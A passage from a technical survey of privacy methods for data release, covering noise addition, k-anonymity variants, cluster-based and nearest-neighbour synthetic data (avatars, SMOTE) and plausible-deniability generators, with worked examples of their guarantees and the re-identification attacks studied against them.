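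Chawla and colleagues prevented the leak with a method they call *cross-training*. The data holder randomly splits the records into two sets, A and B, then divides the space into equal cubes, keeps subdividing any cube that holds 2t or more records from B, and publishes the final counts. The data holder then adds Gaussian noise to each record in A, with a standard deviation in every attribute equal to the side length of the cube the record falls in. Cubes are smaller where records are closer together, so records in dense regions still receive less noise, but the amount now depends only on counts that are safe to publish. With this design, the chance of isolating anyone is again exponentially small in the number of attributes.

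The proof assumes the records are spread uniformly over a cube and the intruder has no background knowledge. Uniform data have no dense clusters or real outliers, which are the reason for varying the noise. The proof for the published counts does extend to mixtures of well-separated cubes.

The constants also allow very close guesses. The proof for the counts uses c = 121, so with t = 10, a guess 100 times closer to Ann than to the tenth-nearest record would not count as isolating her. Chawla and colleagues say that small changes to the proof would reduce c to about 30, and for the noisy records in A it is about 10. Finally, the definition requires the intruder to guess the whole record, so someone who works out a combination of three attributes that only Ann has, but is badly wrong about the others, has not isolated her. Chawla and colleagues considered this the most important conceptual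 problem their work left open.

### Counting the records that fit better

*On Unifying Privacy and Uncertain Data Models* (Aggarwal, 2008) treats a noisy record as uncertain data, because the released value comes with a probability distribution for the true value. In this model, an intruder has a list of real records and tries to work out which one produced a given noisy record. A real record's *expected anonymity* is the number of real records that fit its noisy version at least as well as it does, averaged over the noise.

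Suppose that the data holder adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every attribute. A neighbour at distance d fits better than the true source if the noise carries the record more than halfway towards that neighbour. Along any one direction the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so this happens with probability 1 − Φ(d/2σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The true source counts as one, so

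expected k = 1 + ∑ (1 − Φ(dᵢ/2σ)),

where the sum runs over all the other records and dᵢ is the distance to each.

If a person has nine neighbours, all at distance 1, and the target is k = 3, each neighbour has to fit better with probability 2/9, or about 22%. Φ(z) reaches 78% at z ≈ 0.765, so 1/(2σ) ≈ 0.765 and σ ≈ 0.65. For an outlier whose nine neighbours are all at distance 10, the same calculation gives σ ≈ 6.5. Expected k rises steadily with σ, so a simple search finds the right noise for each record. However, no neighbour can fit better more than half the time, so a record's expected k in a file of n records cannot exceed (n + 1)/2.

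Sizing noise to each record takes much less noise than protecting every record with the same amount. In a dataset of 1,000 people, 990 might need σ = 0.65 and ten might need σ = 6.5. Giving everyone 0.65 leaves the ten outliers with an expected k of almost exactly 1. Giving everyone 6.5 protects the outliers, but makes the total noise variance about 50 times what individual sizing requires. With individual sizing, the ten outliers still account for half of the total noise variance, so analyses of unusual people lose the most accuracy.

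A chapter on dimensionality in the 2008 handbook *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* reports results for 10,000 records with noise that was not adapted to each record. With Gaussian noise and one attribute, an average of 4,552 records fitted as well as the true one, close to the ceiling of about 5,000. With 100 attributes the average was still 1,824, but beyond 64 attributes the count for the worst-protected 1% of records was only between five and ten. Uniform noise did much worse as attributes were added. Its average fell from 9,646 with one attribute to 152 with 100, and beyond 64 attributes every record in the worst-protected 1% had a count of 1, which means no protection. Uniform noise has a limited range, so a candidate that falls outside it in even one attribute is ruled out.

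### Why extra attributes help one proof and hurt the other

In the proofs by Chawla and colleagues, more attributes made isolation less likely, but Aggarwal (2007) concluded that randomisation cannot effectively protect records with many attributes once the analysis takes public information into account. The two results are compatible because the intruders have different tasks. The intruder in Chawla and colleagues' proofs has to reconstruct a record from its noisy version, which is harder when there are more attributes to get right. Aggarwal's intruder has a list of candidates and only has to pick the source, so extra attributes help.

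The table below uses Aggarwal's formula to show how large the difference is, again for a record with nine neighbours at distance 1. The middle column uses the Gaussian noise of Chawla and colleagues, with a typical total length equal to a t-radius of 1. The last column shows how far a record typically has to move for an expected k of 3.

| Attributes | Expected k when the noise has length 1 | Distance moved for an expected k of 3 |
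|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 6.5 |

With 100 attributes, noise as large as the distance from a record to its neighbours almost never makes a neighbour fit the noisy record better than the true source does. To reach an expected k of 3, the data holder has to move the record more than six times that distance. This takes the record out of its neighbourhood, so an analyst can no longer see the local patterns that sizing noise to each record was meant to preserve.

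### How much an expected k of 3 guarantees

Expected k is an average over the possible draws of noise, but the data holder publishes only one draw. Suppose the nine neighbours at distance 1 all have the same values. If the noise moves the record more than halfway towards them, all nine fit it better than the true source does; otherwise, none do. The count is therefore 10 with probability 22% and 1 with probability 78%, which averages to 3. An intruder who picks the best-fitting record will identify this person 78% of the time, whereas Soria Comas's probabilistic k-anonymity would limit that probability to 1/3. If the nine neighbours instead lie in directions at right angles to one another, the expected k is still 3, but the true source is the best fit in only about 10% of draws.

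The count also doesn't account for what the intruder believed beforehand. Suppose the noise in this example happens to be zero. Each neighbour is then 0.31 times as likely as the true source to have produced the released values. An intruder who considered all ten people equally plausible gives the true source a probability of 1/(1 + 9 × 0.31), or 26%, even though its values match the released ones exactly. If the intruder knows that eight of the neighbours are not in the file, the probability rises to 1/(1 + 0.31), or 76%. The data holder chose σ as if all nine neighbours would provide cover, but cannot know which of them an intruder can rule out.

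Finally, σ depends on private data. Analysts need it to correct for the noise, but in a file where most records have a σ of 0.65, a published σ of 6.5 marks its record as an outlier and reveals roughly how far away its nearest neighbours are. A data holder could instead compute σ from counts on a separate part of the file, as in cross-training, but the noise would then match each record's neighbours less closely.

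### Restoring the original distribution

Adding independent noise to records makes the data more spread out. This is a problem for analysts who need to compare populations, such as an insurer using its current members' costs to predict costs in a new market. *Distribution-Preserving k-Anonymity* (Wei, Ramamurthy and Varshney, 2017) proposes a method that keeps the distribution of the quasi-identifiers intact.

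The method first groups the records into clusters of at least k similar people. Ordinary k-anonymisation by clustering would then replace each person's quasi-identifiers with the centre of their cluster. This leaves far fewer distinct values, and Wei and colleagues point out that optimal centres are distributed differently from the original data. When there are many clusters, the density of the centres is proportional to the cube root of the density of the data, so a region with eight times as many people gets only twice as many centres.

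In the resampling version of their method, each row instead receives quasi-identifiers drawn at random, with replacement, from those in its cluster. The sensitive value, here the person's health cost, stays where it was. If the ages in a cluster are 30, 31, 31, 33 and 35, each row shows 31 with probability 2/5, so on average two rows show it, as before. The same is true in every cluster, so each combination of values keeps its expected frequency in the whole file. Drawing without replacement would amount to the shuffle that Soria Comas uses. (Some generators interpolate between neighbours instead of reusing their values.)

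The Gaussian version draws each row's quasi-identifiers from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of its cluster, plus a little extra spread. Outliers end up in clusters that cover a wide area, so their noise is again larger. A second step, Rosenblatt's transformation, restores the original distribution one attribute at a time. If a noisy age is higher than 60% of the noisy ages, the data holder replaces it with the real age that is higher than 60% of the real ages. For income, the data holder finds the row's rank among records with the same noisy age and assigns the income at that rank among real people of the newly assigned age. This also preserves the relations between attributes.

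Wei and colleagues stress that their method adds noise to reshape the distribution, not to anonymise. The protection comes from the clustering, because the later steps treat the values in a cluster as a set and ignore which member had which value. The argument is not quite complete, since the clustering uses health costs, so the clusters depend to some extent on who had which cost.

Preserving the distribution also limits how well the method protects outliers. Both versions release only combinations of quasi-identifiers that occur in the real data, each about as often as it occurs there. A unique combination therefore appears in the release once on average, often with another person's cost. An intruder cannot be sure which cost belongs to the person with that combination, but can still see that someone with those attributes is in the file.

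### Re-identification and prediction in the health survey

Wei and colleagues tested the method on an insurer's file they simulated from the 2005 Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US government survey with just over 15,000 records. The quasi-identifiers were gender, age group, education and income level. In each trial they matched every original record to the nearest released one, breaking ties at random, and counted a success when both records belonged to the same person. They ran 1,000 trials for k = 5 and 2,000 for k = 10, and calculated a success rate for each of the 310 combinations of quasi-identifiers in the file.

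With ordinary k-anonymisation at k = 5, the rates ranged from 0 to about 20%, which is the nominal 1/k. A few were slightly higher, which Wei and colleagues attribute to chance. This is plausible because, with a true rate of 20%, the observed rate typically varies by 1.3 percentage points over 1,000 trials. Resampling gave similar rates, slightly lower for a large majority of combinations and higher for a few. The Gaussian version had much lower rates than either. The pattern was the same at k = 10. At larger values of k, the average rate for resampling rose above that for ordinary k-anonymisation, and the Gaussian version's advantage shrank considerably, but all three averages stayed below 1/k.

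These frequencies come from one simple attack. The Gaussian version did well largely because its extra spread often moves a record so far that the nearest match is somebody else's. Wei and colleagues note that less spread would raise the risk, and an intruder who knew the mechanism could allow for such moves. The attributes were also coarse. Even half of the survey would average about 24 records per combination of attributes, so many people were in a group of more than five before any processing. Averages over such a file are weak evidence about outliers.

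The benefit for prediction was large. Wei and colleagues fitted a flexible regression of health costs on the four attributes. With ordinary k-anonymisation at k = 1,000, the regression underestimated the average cost by 53%, but with both new versions the bias stayed almost constant as k increased. They conclude that cost prediction from ordinary k-anonymised data can fail once k exceeds ten or twenty. When the target population also differed from the insurer's current members, the Gaussian version had more bias than resampling, possibly because moving people further weakens the link between their attributes and their costs. That link was already weak, since the four attributes explained only about 2% to 3.5% of the variation in individual costs in the tests on new markets without any privacy protection.

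## Can synthetic records be drawn from groups of at least k people?

Wei and colleagues cluster people into groups of at least k, but every combination of quasi-identifiers they release still belongs to a real person. A data holder can instead compute a few statistics for each group and draw new records from those statistics alone, so that each synthetic record depends on at least k people. This protects people less than it seems to, because a record can depend much more on some of them than on others, and because an intruder can sometimes work backwards from a group's statistics to one of its members.

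### Keeping only group statistics

The simplest method of this kind is *microaggregation*, the ordinary k-anonymisation by clustering that Wei and colleagues used for comparison. It replaces each record with the mean or median of its cluster. Using the mean, three patients aged 61, 64 and 70 would all appear as 65. If the averaging covers every quasi-identifier, the table is k-anonymous, so k is a proved bound, with the usual gaps. But the method removes most of the variety in the data. Oganian and Domingo-Ferrer (2017), in *Local synthesis for disclosure limitation that satisfies probabilistic k-anonymity criterion*, microaggregated a file of 19,502 hospital patients in groups of 200 and were left with only 97 distinct records.

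Charu Aggarwal and Philip Yu's 2004 *condensation* method restores variation among the records. For each group of at least k records, the data holder keeps only the number of records, the sum of each attribute and the sum of the products of each pair of attributes. The data holder uses these to calculate the group's means and covariances, then draws new records that match them on average. In this method k is a minimum group size, which does not by itself limit what an intruder can infer.

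### Local synthesis

Oganian and Domingo-Ferrer's *local synthesis* also draws new records cluster by cluster, but it chooses clusters that suit the model used for drawing. For numerical attributes, this model is a mixture of Gaussian distributions. It describes the density of the data at a point x as

f(x) = ∑ π_g f_g(x),

where the sum runs over the clusters, π_g is the share of records in cluster g, and f_g is a Gaussian with that cluster's own mean and covariance. The data holder fits the mixture by alternating two steps. The first computes the probability that each record belongs to each cluster, and the second uses these probabilities as weights to re-estimate every cluster's share, mean and covariance. A standard score that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters decides how many clusters to use.

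The privacy parameter k sets a minimum of k/n for every share π_g. If the smallest share is below this minimum, the data holder adds the same amount to every share and rescales them to sum to 1, choosing the amount so that the smallest share becomes exactly k/n. With 1,000 records and k = 60, the minimum is 6%, so shares of 2%, 38% and 60% become 6%, 37% and 57%.

Finally, the data holder draws as many records from each cluster's Gaussian as the cluster originally had. Random draws would match the cluster's means and covariances only on average, so Oganian and Domingo-Ferrer shift and rescale them until the match is exact. The whole file's means and covariances are then exact too. For a single attribute, the overall variance is

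σ² = ∑ π_g (σ_g² + (μ_g − μ)²),

which adds the spread within clusters to the spread between their means, and the method preserves both. Skewness and other higher-order features survive only approximately, and they survive better when the real clusters are close to Gaussian.

Oganian and Domingo-Ferrer tested the method with k = 60 on two medical files. THYROID contains age and four hormone measurements, and NEOPLASM contains the age, length of stay and charges of 19,502 patients with tumours. To measure utility, they pooled real and released records, fitted a regression to tell them apart, and scored how far its predicted probabilities were from 1/2. A lower score means the released data are harder to distinguish from the real data.

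| Method | Score, THYROID | Score, NEOPLASM | Average change in regression coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local synthesis | 23 | 68 | 0.6% |
| Microaggregation clusters, then synthesis | 107 | 142 | 0.7% |
| Noise addition | 301 | 120 | 4.6% |
| Plain microaggregation | 276 | 105 | 8.9% |
| Fully synthetic, no clusters | 566 | 1,390 | 12.5% |

The last column is a weak test of the first two methods, because linear regression coefficients depend only on means and covariances, which both methods preserve by design. The scores are more informative, and so are the third-order moments of THYROID, which measure skewness. The moments changed by 0.6% on average under local synthesis and by 17% in the fully synthetic data. Raising k to 200 and then 400 on THYROID increased the score from 23 to 77 and then 95, but both were still better than any other method's score. With fifteen yes-or-no attributes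 added, local synthesis scored 121 and full synthesis 691. The fully synthetic data came from a chain of regressions fitted to the whole file, which is a weak method to compare against when patients fall into distinct groups.

Oganian and Domingo-Ferrer support the privacy claim with a short argument rather than a theorem. They reason that the probability of re-identification cannot exceed 1/k because the method synthesises records within clusters of at least k. But fully synthetic records have no correct links to original records, so there is no probability of a correct link for probabilistic k-anonymity to limit. They assign k = n even to the file synthesised without clusters.

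The floor also sets a minimum for a cluster's share, but not for the number of people behind its statistics. In the example with 1,000 records, the floor raises the smallest cluster's share from 2% to 6%, but if that cluster lies far from the others, its mean and covariance still come from the same 20 people. This did not matter in the two tests, where the smallest clusters had 63 and 93 records. A data holder who relies on k should count the records in each cluster and merge the small clusters.

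### What an intruder can work out from a group's statistics

A group of one has no protection, because its mean is the record itself. A group of two is no better if the data holder preserves the covariances. If a pair's mean age is 45 and the standard deviation (dividing by two) is 5, the ages must be 40 and 50. With several attributes, an intruder can use the covariances to work out which values belong together and recover both complete records. Three records generally cannot be recovered this way, but if they have many attributes, every synthetic record drawn from the group's mean and covariance lies in the plane through the three real records.

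Larger groups fail when one member is extreme. Suppose nine people in a group of ten earn 40,000 and the tenth earns 1,040,000. The mean is 140,000 and the standard deviation is 300,000. At least one person must be 300,000 or more from the mean, and must earn at least 440,000 because incomes cannot be negative. An intruder who knows what the other nine earn can subtract their incomes from the group's total of 1,400,000 to get the tenth person's exact income. The outlier also distorts the synthetic data for the rest of the group, because about a third of the incomes drawn from a Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation would be negative.

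Groups whose members are too similar have the opposite problem, which l-diversity addresses in k-anonymous tables. If all ten members have the same diagnosis, every record drawn from the group will show it, and clustering by similarity makes such groups more common. A larger k reduces all these risks but removes none of them, because someone who knows every member's record but one can always calculate the last from exact statistics.

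### A theorem on accuracy

For a long time, no one had proved how much information microaggregation loses. *Covariance's Loss is Privacy's Gain* (Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin, 2022) gives a proof for records made up of yes-or-no attributes. It measures accuracy by *marginals*, such as the fraction of people who both smoke and have diabetes, which is a two-way marginal.

The method first finds the few directions in which the records vary most and lays a grid over the space they span. It assigns each record to the nearest grid point, then splits and merges these rough groups until all have the same size, which is n/G for n records and G groups. The data holder averages the records in each group and draws from these averages at random to get as many synthetic records as needed. They then turn the fractions in each drawn average back into yes or no at random. If 3 of 10 people in a group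 smoke, a record drawn from that group is a smoker with probability 0.3.

The main theorem for this procedure is that, when G and the number of synthetic records are both large, most marginals of the synthetic data are close to the real ones. This holds for marginals of any fixed number of attributes, with no assumption about how the real records are distributed. The running time grows polynomially with the numbers of records and attributes. The restriction to "most" matters because, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can produce differentially private synthetic data that preserve all marginals, even just the two-way ones.

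However, the guaranteed accuracy improves very slowly as the number of groups, G, grows. Ignoring constant factors, the error bound is the square root of (log log G) / (log G). This is 0.53 for a thousand groups and 0.44 for a million, on a scale where no error can exceed 1. Boedihardjo and colleagues show that no other way of grouping could do much better on the least favourable data. Real records usually cluster more than such data, so the method may work well on them, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a hospital with 5,000 patients.

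The procedure in this theorem is anonymous by definition. Boedihardjo and colleagues call a procedure r-anonymous if it averages groups of at least r records and then uses only the averages. Here r is n/G, so larger groups mean more anonymity and a weaker accuracy guarantee. The definition sets a minimum number of people per average but doesn't limit an intruder's confidence, so the attacks on group statistics described above still apply.

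### Where the noise goes

To obtain DP, Boedihardjo and colleagues add noise to the averages. Changing one person's record moves the mean of a group of 100 by only a hundredth of that change, so a little Laplace noise is enough to hide it. The method must also add Laplace noise to the share of records in each group and choose the main directions of variation at random, since they also depend on the data.

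The groups can no longer be equal in size, because splitting and merging them is so sensitive that moving one person into another group can change the membership of every group. Without splitting and merging, some groups may be tiny, and hiding the only member of a group would take a great deal of noise. Boedihardjo and colleagues therefore divide the sum of a small group by a fixed number b instead of by its size. With b = 20, a group whose only member smokes has an average of 0.05 instead of 1, which takes much less noise to hide. The last step moves any noisy values outside the possible range back inside it.

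The result satisfies ε-DP, and most marginals are still accurate if the number of people grows slightly faster than the number of attributes divided by ε. This version no longer has a minimum group size. The noise provides the protection, and the groups only reduce how much noise the data holder needs.

### Avatars: one synthetic patient for each real one

Fixed clusters work poorly for people near a cluster's edge, because their closest neighbours may belong to another cluster. Nearest-neighbour methods form a separate group around each person. *Patient-centric synthetic data generation, no reason to risk re-identification in biomedical data* (Guillaudeux, Rousseau and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, called *avatar*. Several of these researchers work for Octopize, which sells the method.

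The method uses factor analysis to convert each patient's record, a mix of numbers and categories, into coordinates. It then finds the patient's k nearest neighbours and places the avatar at a weighted average of their positions, leaving out the patient's own. Each neighbour's weight is the product of the inverse of its distance from the patient, a random number, and one of the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are assigned in random order. Reversing the factor analysis converts the avatar's position into a patient record.

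Because the fractions shrink, k is a poor measure of how many people contribute substantially to an avatar. With k = 20, equal distances and equal random numbers, the neighbour with the largest weight supplies half of the avatar and the top three supply 87.5%. Unequal distances and random numbers usually concentrate the weight further.

Guillaudeux and colleagues tested k = 20 on an AIDS trial with 2,139 patients and a breast cancer file with 683. In the trial, the hazard ratio between two treatments was 0.49 in the real data (confidence interval 0.39 to 0.63) and 0.40 in the avatars. The avatars' ratio stayed within that interval for any k between 4 and 750. In the cancer file, a model that predicts whether a tumour is malignant performed almost equally well on real and synthetic data.

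The privacy test simulated an intruder who has a patient's real record and picks the closest avatar. The *hidden rate* is the percentage of patients for whom this avatar is not their own. It was 93% in the AIDS trial and 94% in the cancer file, so the intruder succeeded for 7% and 6% of patients. Both success rates are above 1/20, or 5%, so k = 20 did not limit the success rate of even this simple attack to 1/k. The risk also differed between patients. Over 25 repetitions, three patients in the AIDS trial had their own avatar as the closest one at least ten times.

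In *Privacy-by-Design Approach to Generate Two Virtual Clinical Trials for Multiple Sclerosis*, Demuth, Rousseau and colleagues (2025) treat k as a setting to optimise. They generated 1,080 synthetic versions of each of two trials, with k between 2 and 150, and selected the version of each that best reproduced the published results with acceptable privacy. The selected versions had k = 5 and k = 2, and the intruder's success rates were 15.0% and 6.8%, well below the 1/k values of 20% and 50%. The version with the lower k had the lower risk, but the two trials also differ in other ways. Octopize recommends a hidden rate above 90%, which the k = 5 version missed, while Demuth and colleagues accepted any rate above 80%.

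The avatars of unusual patients moved strongly towards the centre of the data. This protects outliers, but it distorts any result that depends on them. With default settings, the average number of active brain lesions after two years in one trial fell from 0.47 in the original data to 0.14 in the avatars. Only four of the 1,080 synthetic versions of the other trial reproduced all its main and secondary measures of effectiveness.

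A more basic problem is that the hidden rate measures the wrong link, the one between a person and their own avatar. Ann's values do not enter her own avatar, but they do enter the avatars of people who have her as a neighbour. If Bob's avatar takes 90% of its weight from Ann, it is almost a copy of her. It is probably also closer to her than her own avatar is, so the hidden rate counts her as protected. In the breast cancer file, at least half of the avatars were at zero distance from some real record. Guillaudeux and colleagues attribute this to low variance and duplicates in the file, which is plausible because its nine features are scored from 1 to 10. The hidden rate does not distinguish such harmless coincidences from copying.

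The French data protection authority has accepted the avatar method as compliant with anonymisation under European law. Guillaudeux and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike differential privacy, the method has no mathematical proof of privacy in advance. Its k is therefore a tuning parameter, and each release has to be measured for evidence that it protects privacy.

### Recovering real people from interpolated records

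An older and much more widely used technique shows how badly neighbour-based synthesis can fail. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates extra examples of a rare class, such as fraudulent payments, so that a model can learn to recognise it. It picks a rare record a and one of its k nearest neighbours b within the class, and creates

new record = a + u(b − a),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Every new record lies on the straight line between two real ones. Whatever the value of k, only two people contribute to it.

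SMOTE's inventors did not design it for privacy, but some organisations now use it to produce synthetic data for sharing. Ganev, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *SMOTE and Mirrors*, show that an intruder who has only the synthetic records can reconstruct the real ones. The intruder looks for sets of three or more synthetic records on one line, then for points where at least three such lines meet. If the attributes are continuous and no three real records lie on a line, each meeting point must be a real record.

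In tests on eight standard datasets, every record the attack reconstructed was real, and on average it found 85% of the real rare records. It found all of them in the four datasets where common records outnumbered rare ones by at least 26 to 1. Such datasets need many synthetic records per real one, so the lines are easy to detect. Reducing k from 5 to 2 gave more protection against this attack, lowering the average from 85% to 52%, because fewer lines then pass through each person's record.

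Ganev and colleagues did not test the attack on avatars. With k = 2, as in one of the two multiple sclerosis datasets, every avatar also lies on a line between two real patients in the factor-analysis space. The attack would still be difficult because the method makes only one avatar per patient, so few lines would contain three avatars. It would be easier if a data holder released many sets of avatars made from the same patients.

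### Adding noise to the interpolation

ε-PrivateSMOTE, which Carvalho, Moniz and colleagues (2022) propose in *Differentially-Private Data Synthetisation for Efficient Re-Identification Risk Control*, adapts SMOTE for privacy. It replaces only the records at highest risk, which are those whose combination of quasi-identifiers occurs at most twice. For each numerical attribute of such a record a, it picks a neighbour b at random and computes

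new value = a + L(b − a),

where L is Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. For a category, it picks one at random from those found among the neighbours. If a and b have the same value, a random amount based on the attribute's standard deviation takes the place of the gap.

Carvalho and colleagues tested the algorithm with ε = 5, which moves half of the values by less than 14% of the gap to the neighbour. If Ann is 40 and the neighbour is 45, her released age is within about eight months of the truth half the time. The algorithm can also make several versions of the same record. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so these versions centre on the real values. An intruder who recognises that they belong together can average much of the noise away.

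Despite its name, the method does not satisfy ε-DP. Records outside the high-risk group stay as they are, so changing one of them can change the release with certainty. The noise on the high-risk records is also too small, because it shrinks with the gap to the neighbour. Suppose ε = 5 and someone aged 40 has a neighbour aged 41. If this person were instead 60 with a neighbour aged 61, a released age of 60 would be e^100 times as likely, but ε-DP allows a factor of at most e^5, or about 148. The number of neighbours (1, 3 or 5 in the tests) is also a tuning parameter and does not guarantee any limit on re-identification.

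Carvalho and colleagues tested the method on 17 datasets against neural generators and differentially private baselines. They report that its synthetic data had competitive privacy risk and gave better predictions, and that the method was at least 15 times faster. They measured risk by trying to link synthetic records to real ones through their quasi-identifiers.

The noise does defeat the reconstruction attack. Ganev and colleagues tested the attack after adding noise to SMOTE records from one dataset. With noise of 10⁻⁷ per attribute, the attack still found every rare record, and 96% of its reconstructions were correct. At 10⁻⁵ it found at most about 10% of the rare records, and at 10⁻³ it found none. The noise in ε-PrivateSMOTE is usually far larger, and choosing a new neighbour for each attribute breaks up the lines anyway.

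Ganev and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which does not depend on synthetic records lying on lines between real ones. It tries to tell from summary statistics of the synthetic data whether a particular person's record was in the original file. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 on average against plain SMOTE. They expect the attack to remain effective against SMOTE variants that place new records in a region around real ones instead of on a line.

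Their results also cast doubt on the kind of test used to support avatars and ε-PrivateSMOTE. On the same SMOTE data, an attack that links records by closeness succeeded only 16% of the time on average. In one dataset it never succeeded, even though reconstruction recovered 83% of that dataset's rare records exactly.

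## Can a generator release only records that k people could explain?

SMOTE records are easy to trace because each could have come from only two real people. If a data holder can count the possible sources of a synthetic record, they can discard any record with too few. Bindschaedler, Shokri and Gunter built a mechanism on this idea in *Plausible Deniability for Privacy-Preserving Data Synthesis (Extended Version)* (2017). Their generator starts each synthetic record from one real record, its seed. It can use any model for which the data holder can calculate how likely each seed is to produce a given result. The data holder then uses a separate *privacy test* to decide whether the result is safe to release.

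### Counting the plausible seeds

In each run, the data holder picks a real record at random as the seed and generates a candidate from it. They then count the real records, including the seed, that could have produced the candidate with similar probability. If there are at least k, they release the candidate. Otherwise, the run produces nothing.

To define "similar", let p(y | d) be the probability that the generator turns a real record d into the synthetic record y. A candidate y with seed d₁ has *(k, γ)-plausible deniability* if the file contains at least k − 1 other records d₂, …, d_k such that, for every pair among the k,

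1/γ ≤ p(y | dᵢ) / p(y | dⱼ) ≤ γ.

A larger k demands a larger crowd, and a γ closer to 1 demands that its members be more nearly interchangeable.

The test enforces this condition with fixed bands of probability. If γ = 2, the bands run from 1 to 1/2, 1/2 to 1/4, 1/4 to 1/8 and so on. A real record counts as a plausible seed only if its probability falls in the same band as the actual seed's. The table shows a file of six people and one candidate.

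| Person | Probability of producing the candidate | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Bea | 0.20 | 1/8 to 1/4 |
| Carl | 0.15 | 1/8 to 1/4 |
| Ann | 0.13 | 1/8 to 1/4 |
| Dan | 0.06 | 1/32 to 1/16 |
| Eve | 0.01 | 1/128 to 1/64 |
| Finn | 0 | none |

If Bea's record was the seed, three records fall in the candidate's band, so the candidate passes with k = 3 and fails with k = 4. If the same candidate had come from Dan's record, it would fail even with k = 2, because nobody else is in Dan's band.

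Fixed bands are stricter than the definition. Two records with probabilities of 0.13 and 0.12 are almost equally likely, but they lie on either side of 1/8, so neither counts towards the other's crowd. But fixed bands make the mechanism much easier to analyse, because adding a person to the file changes the count in only one band.

An intruder's confidence can exceed 1/3 even when a candidate passes with k = 3. All seeds are equally likely beforehand, so an intruder who knows the whole file and sees the candidate released would calculate a probability of 0.20/(0.20 + 0.15 + 0.13), or 42%, that Bea's record was the seed. In general, the definition and the test together imply a limit of γ/(γ + k − 1) on this probability for any one person's record. With k = 50 and γ = 4, the limit is 7.5%, and lowering it to 1/50 would take k = 197.

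### What a pass gives away

Suppose k = 3, and an intruder who knows everyone else's record in the example wants to find out whether Ann is in the file. Without her, the band would contain only Bea and Carl, so the candidate could never pass. Its release therefore proves that Ann is in the file. This violates differential privacy (DP) for every ε, because the release has zero probability without Ann's record and a positive probability with it. Filters that delete exact copies of real records have a similar flaw, because, as *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) points out, a record's absence from a large release can reveal that it was in the training data.

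Bindschaedler and colleagues fix the leak by randomizing the threshold. For each candidate, the data holder adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 1/ε₀ to k, and the candidate passes if its count of plausible seeds is at least this noisy threshold. With k = 3 and ε₀ = 1, a count of 3 passes half the time and a count of 2 passes 18% of the time. One extra plausible seed multiplies the chance of passing by at most e^ε₀.

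Ann's presence also matters because her record might be the seed. With both effects included, a run releases this candidate with probability 4.1% if Ann is in the file and 1.4% if she isn't. Seeing the candidate therefore roughly triples the odds that she is in the file, but no longer proves that she is.

Because of the noise, k is no longer a strict minimum. With k = 50 and ε₀ = 1, a candidate with exactly 50 plausible seeds fails half the time, one with 49 passes 18% of the time, and one with 40 passes about once in 44,000 tries. A data holder who wants to reject almost every candidate with fewer than 50 plausible seeds can raise k. At k = 70, a candidate with 49 plausible seeds passes less than once in two billion tries.

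### The link to differential privacy

Bindschaedler and colleagues prove that the noisy test makes the mechanism differentially private. Take two files that differ by one person and have at least k records each. For any whole number t from 1 to k − 1, the mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with

δ = e^(−ε₀(k − t)) and ε = ε₀ + ln(1 + γ/t).

The proof fixes one candidate and adds Ann's record to the file, which can change the count only in her own band. If that band contained fewer than t records before, her record may make the candidate far more likely, or possible for the first time, so no ratio can bound the change. But the count is then so far below k that the candidate almost never passes, and δ covers the rare exceptions.

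If the band already contained at least t records, Ann's record is at most γ times as likely to produce the candidate as any of them. Adding her record therefore multiplies the chance of generating the candidate from that band by at most 1 + γ/t. It also multiplies the candidate's chance of passing by at most e^ε₀. ε is the logarithm of the product of these two factors.

The data holder never sets t, which appears only in the analysis. The guarantees for all values of t hold at the same time, and the table gives four of them for k = 50, γ = 4 and ε₀ = 1.

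| t | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.61 | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| 10 | 1.34 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 29 | 1.13 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 40 | 1.10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

At t = 29, ε is about 1.13 and δ is about 8 in 10 billion, which is a reasonably strong guarantee. However, ε cannot fall below ε₀, and a smaller ε₀ makes the threshold noisier, which requires a larger k. With ε₀ = 0.1 and the same t and δ, ε drops to 0.23 but k has to rise to 239.

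### The cost of releasing a whole file

The theorem covers a single released record, as Bindschaedler and colleagues say in their discussion. The simplest rule for a whole dataset is to add up the privacy losses of its records. At an ε of 1.13 per record, 1,000 records give a total ε of about 1,130, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

DP also has a more economical rule, called advanced composition. For m releases, each with privacy loss ε, it gives a total of

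ε√(2m ln(1/δ″)) + mε(e^ε − 1),

where δ″ is a small extra failure probability. This rule helps only if each release has a small ε. Once ε exceeds about 0.69, the second term alone is larger than the plain sum mε, and with ε₀ = 1 every record is above that level.

Suppose the data holder wants a good guarantee for the whole file, with a total ε of 1 and a total δ of about 2 in a billion, and uses γ = 4. For 1,000 synthetic records, the formulas limit ε to about 0.005 per record, and k must be about 11,000 even with the best choice of ε₀ and t. For a million records, k must be about 400,000, or more than 300,000 with γ close to 1. Few candidates could pass such a test unless the generator's output barely depended on its seed.

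The theorem also bounds only the probabilities of released records, so it does not cover runs that release nothing. Suppose everyone in a file of 735,000 people except Ann resembles thousands of others. Practically every candidate would pass if Ann were not in the file, but with her in it, about one run in 735,000 starts from her record and is likely to fail. Someone who learned the exact number of failures in several million runs could probably tell whether she was there. If the data holder announced the number of runs, anyone could find the number of failures by subtracting the number of released records. It is therefore safer to fix the number of records in advance and run the generator until that many have passed.

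Ma, Wu and Yan (2026), in *REAEDP*, use the mechanism this way, drawing again whenever a candidate fails. They state the same formulas for ε and δ. Strictly, drawing again divides each record's probability of release by the overall pass rate. In a large file this hardly affects ε, but it divides δ by about that rate, so a pass rate of 50% roughly doubles δ.

### A census generator with a separately protected model

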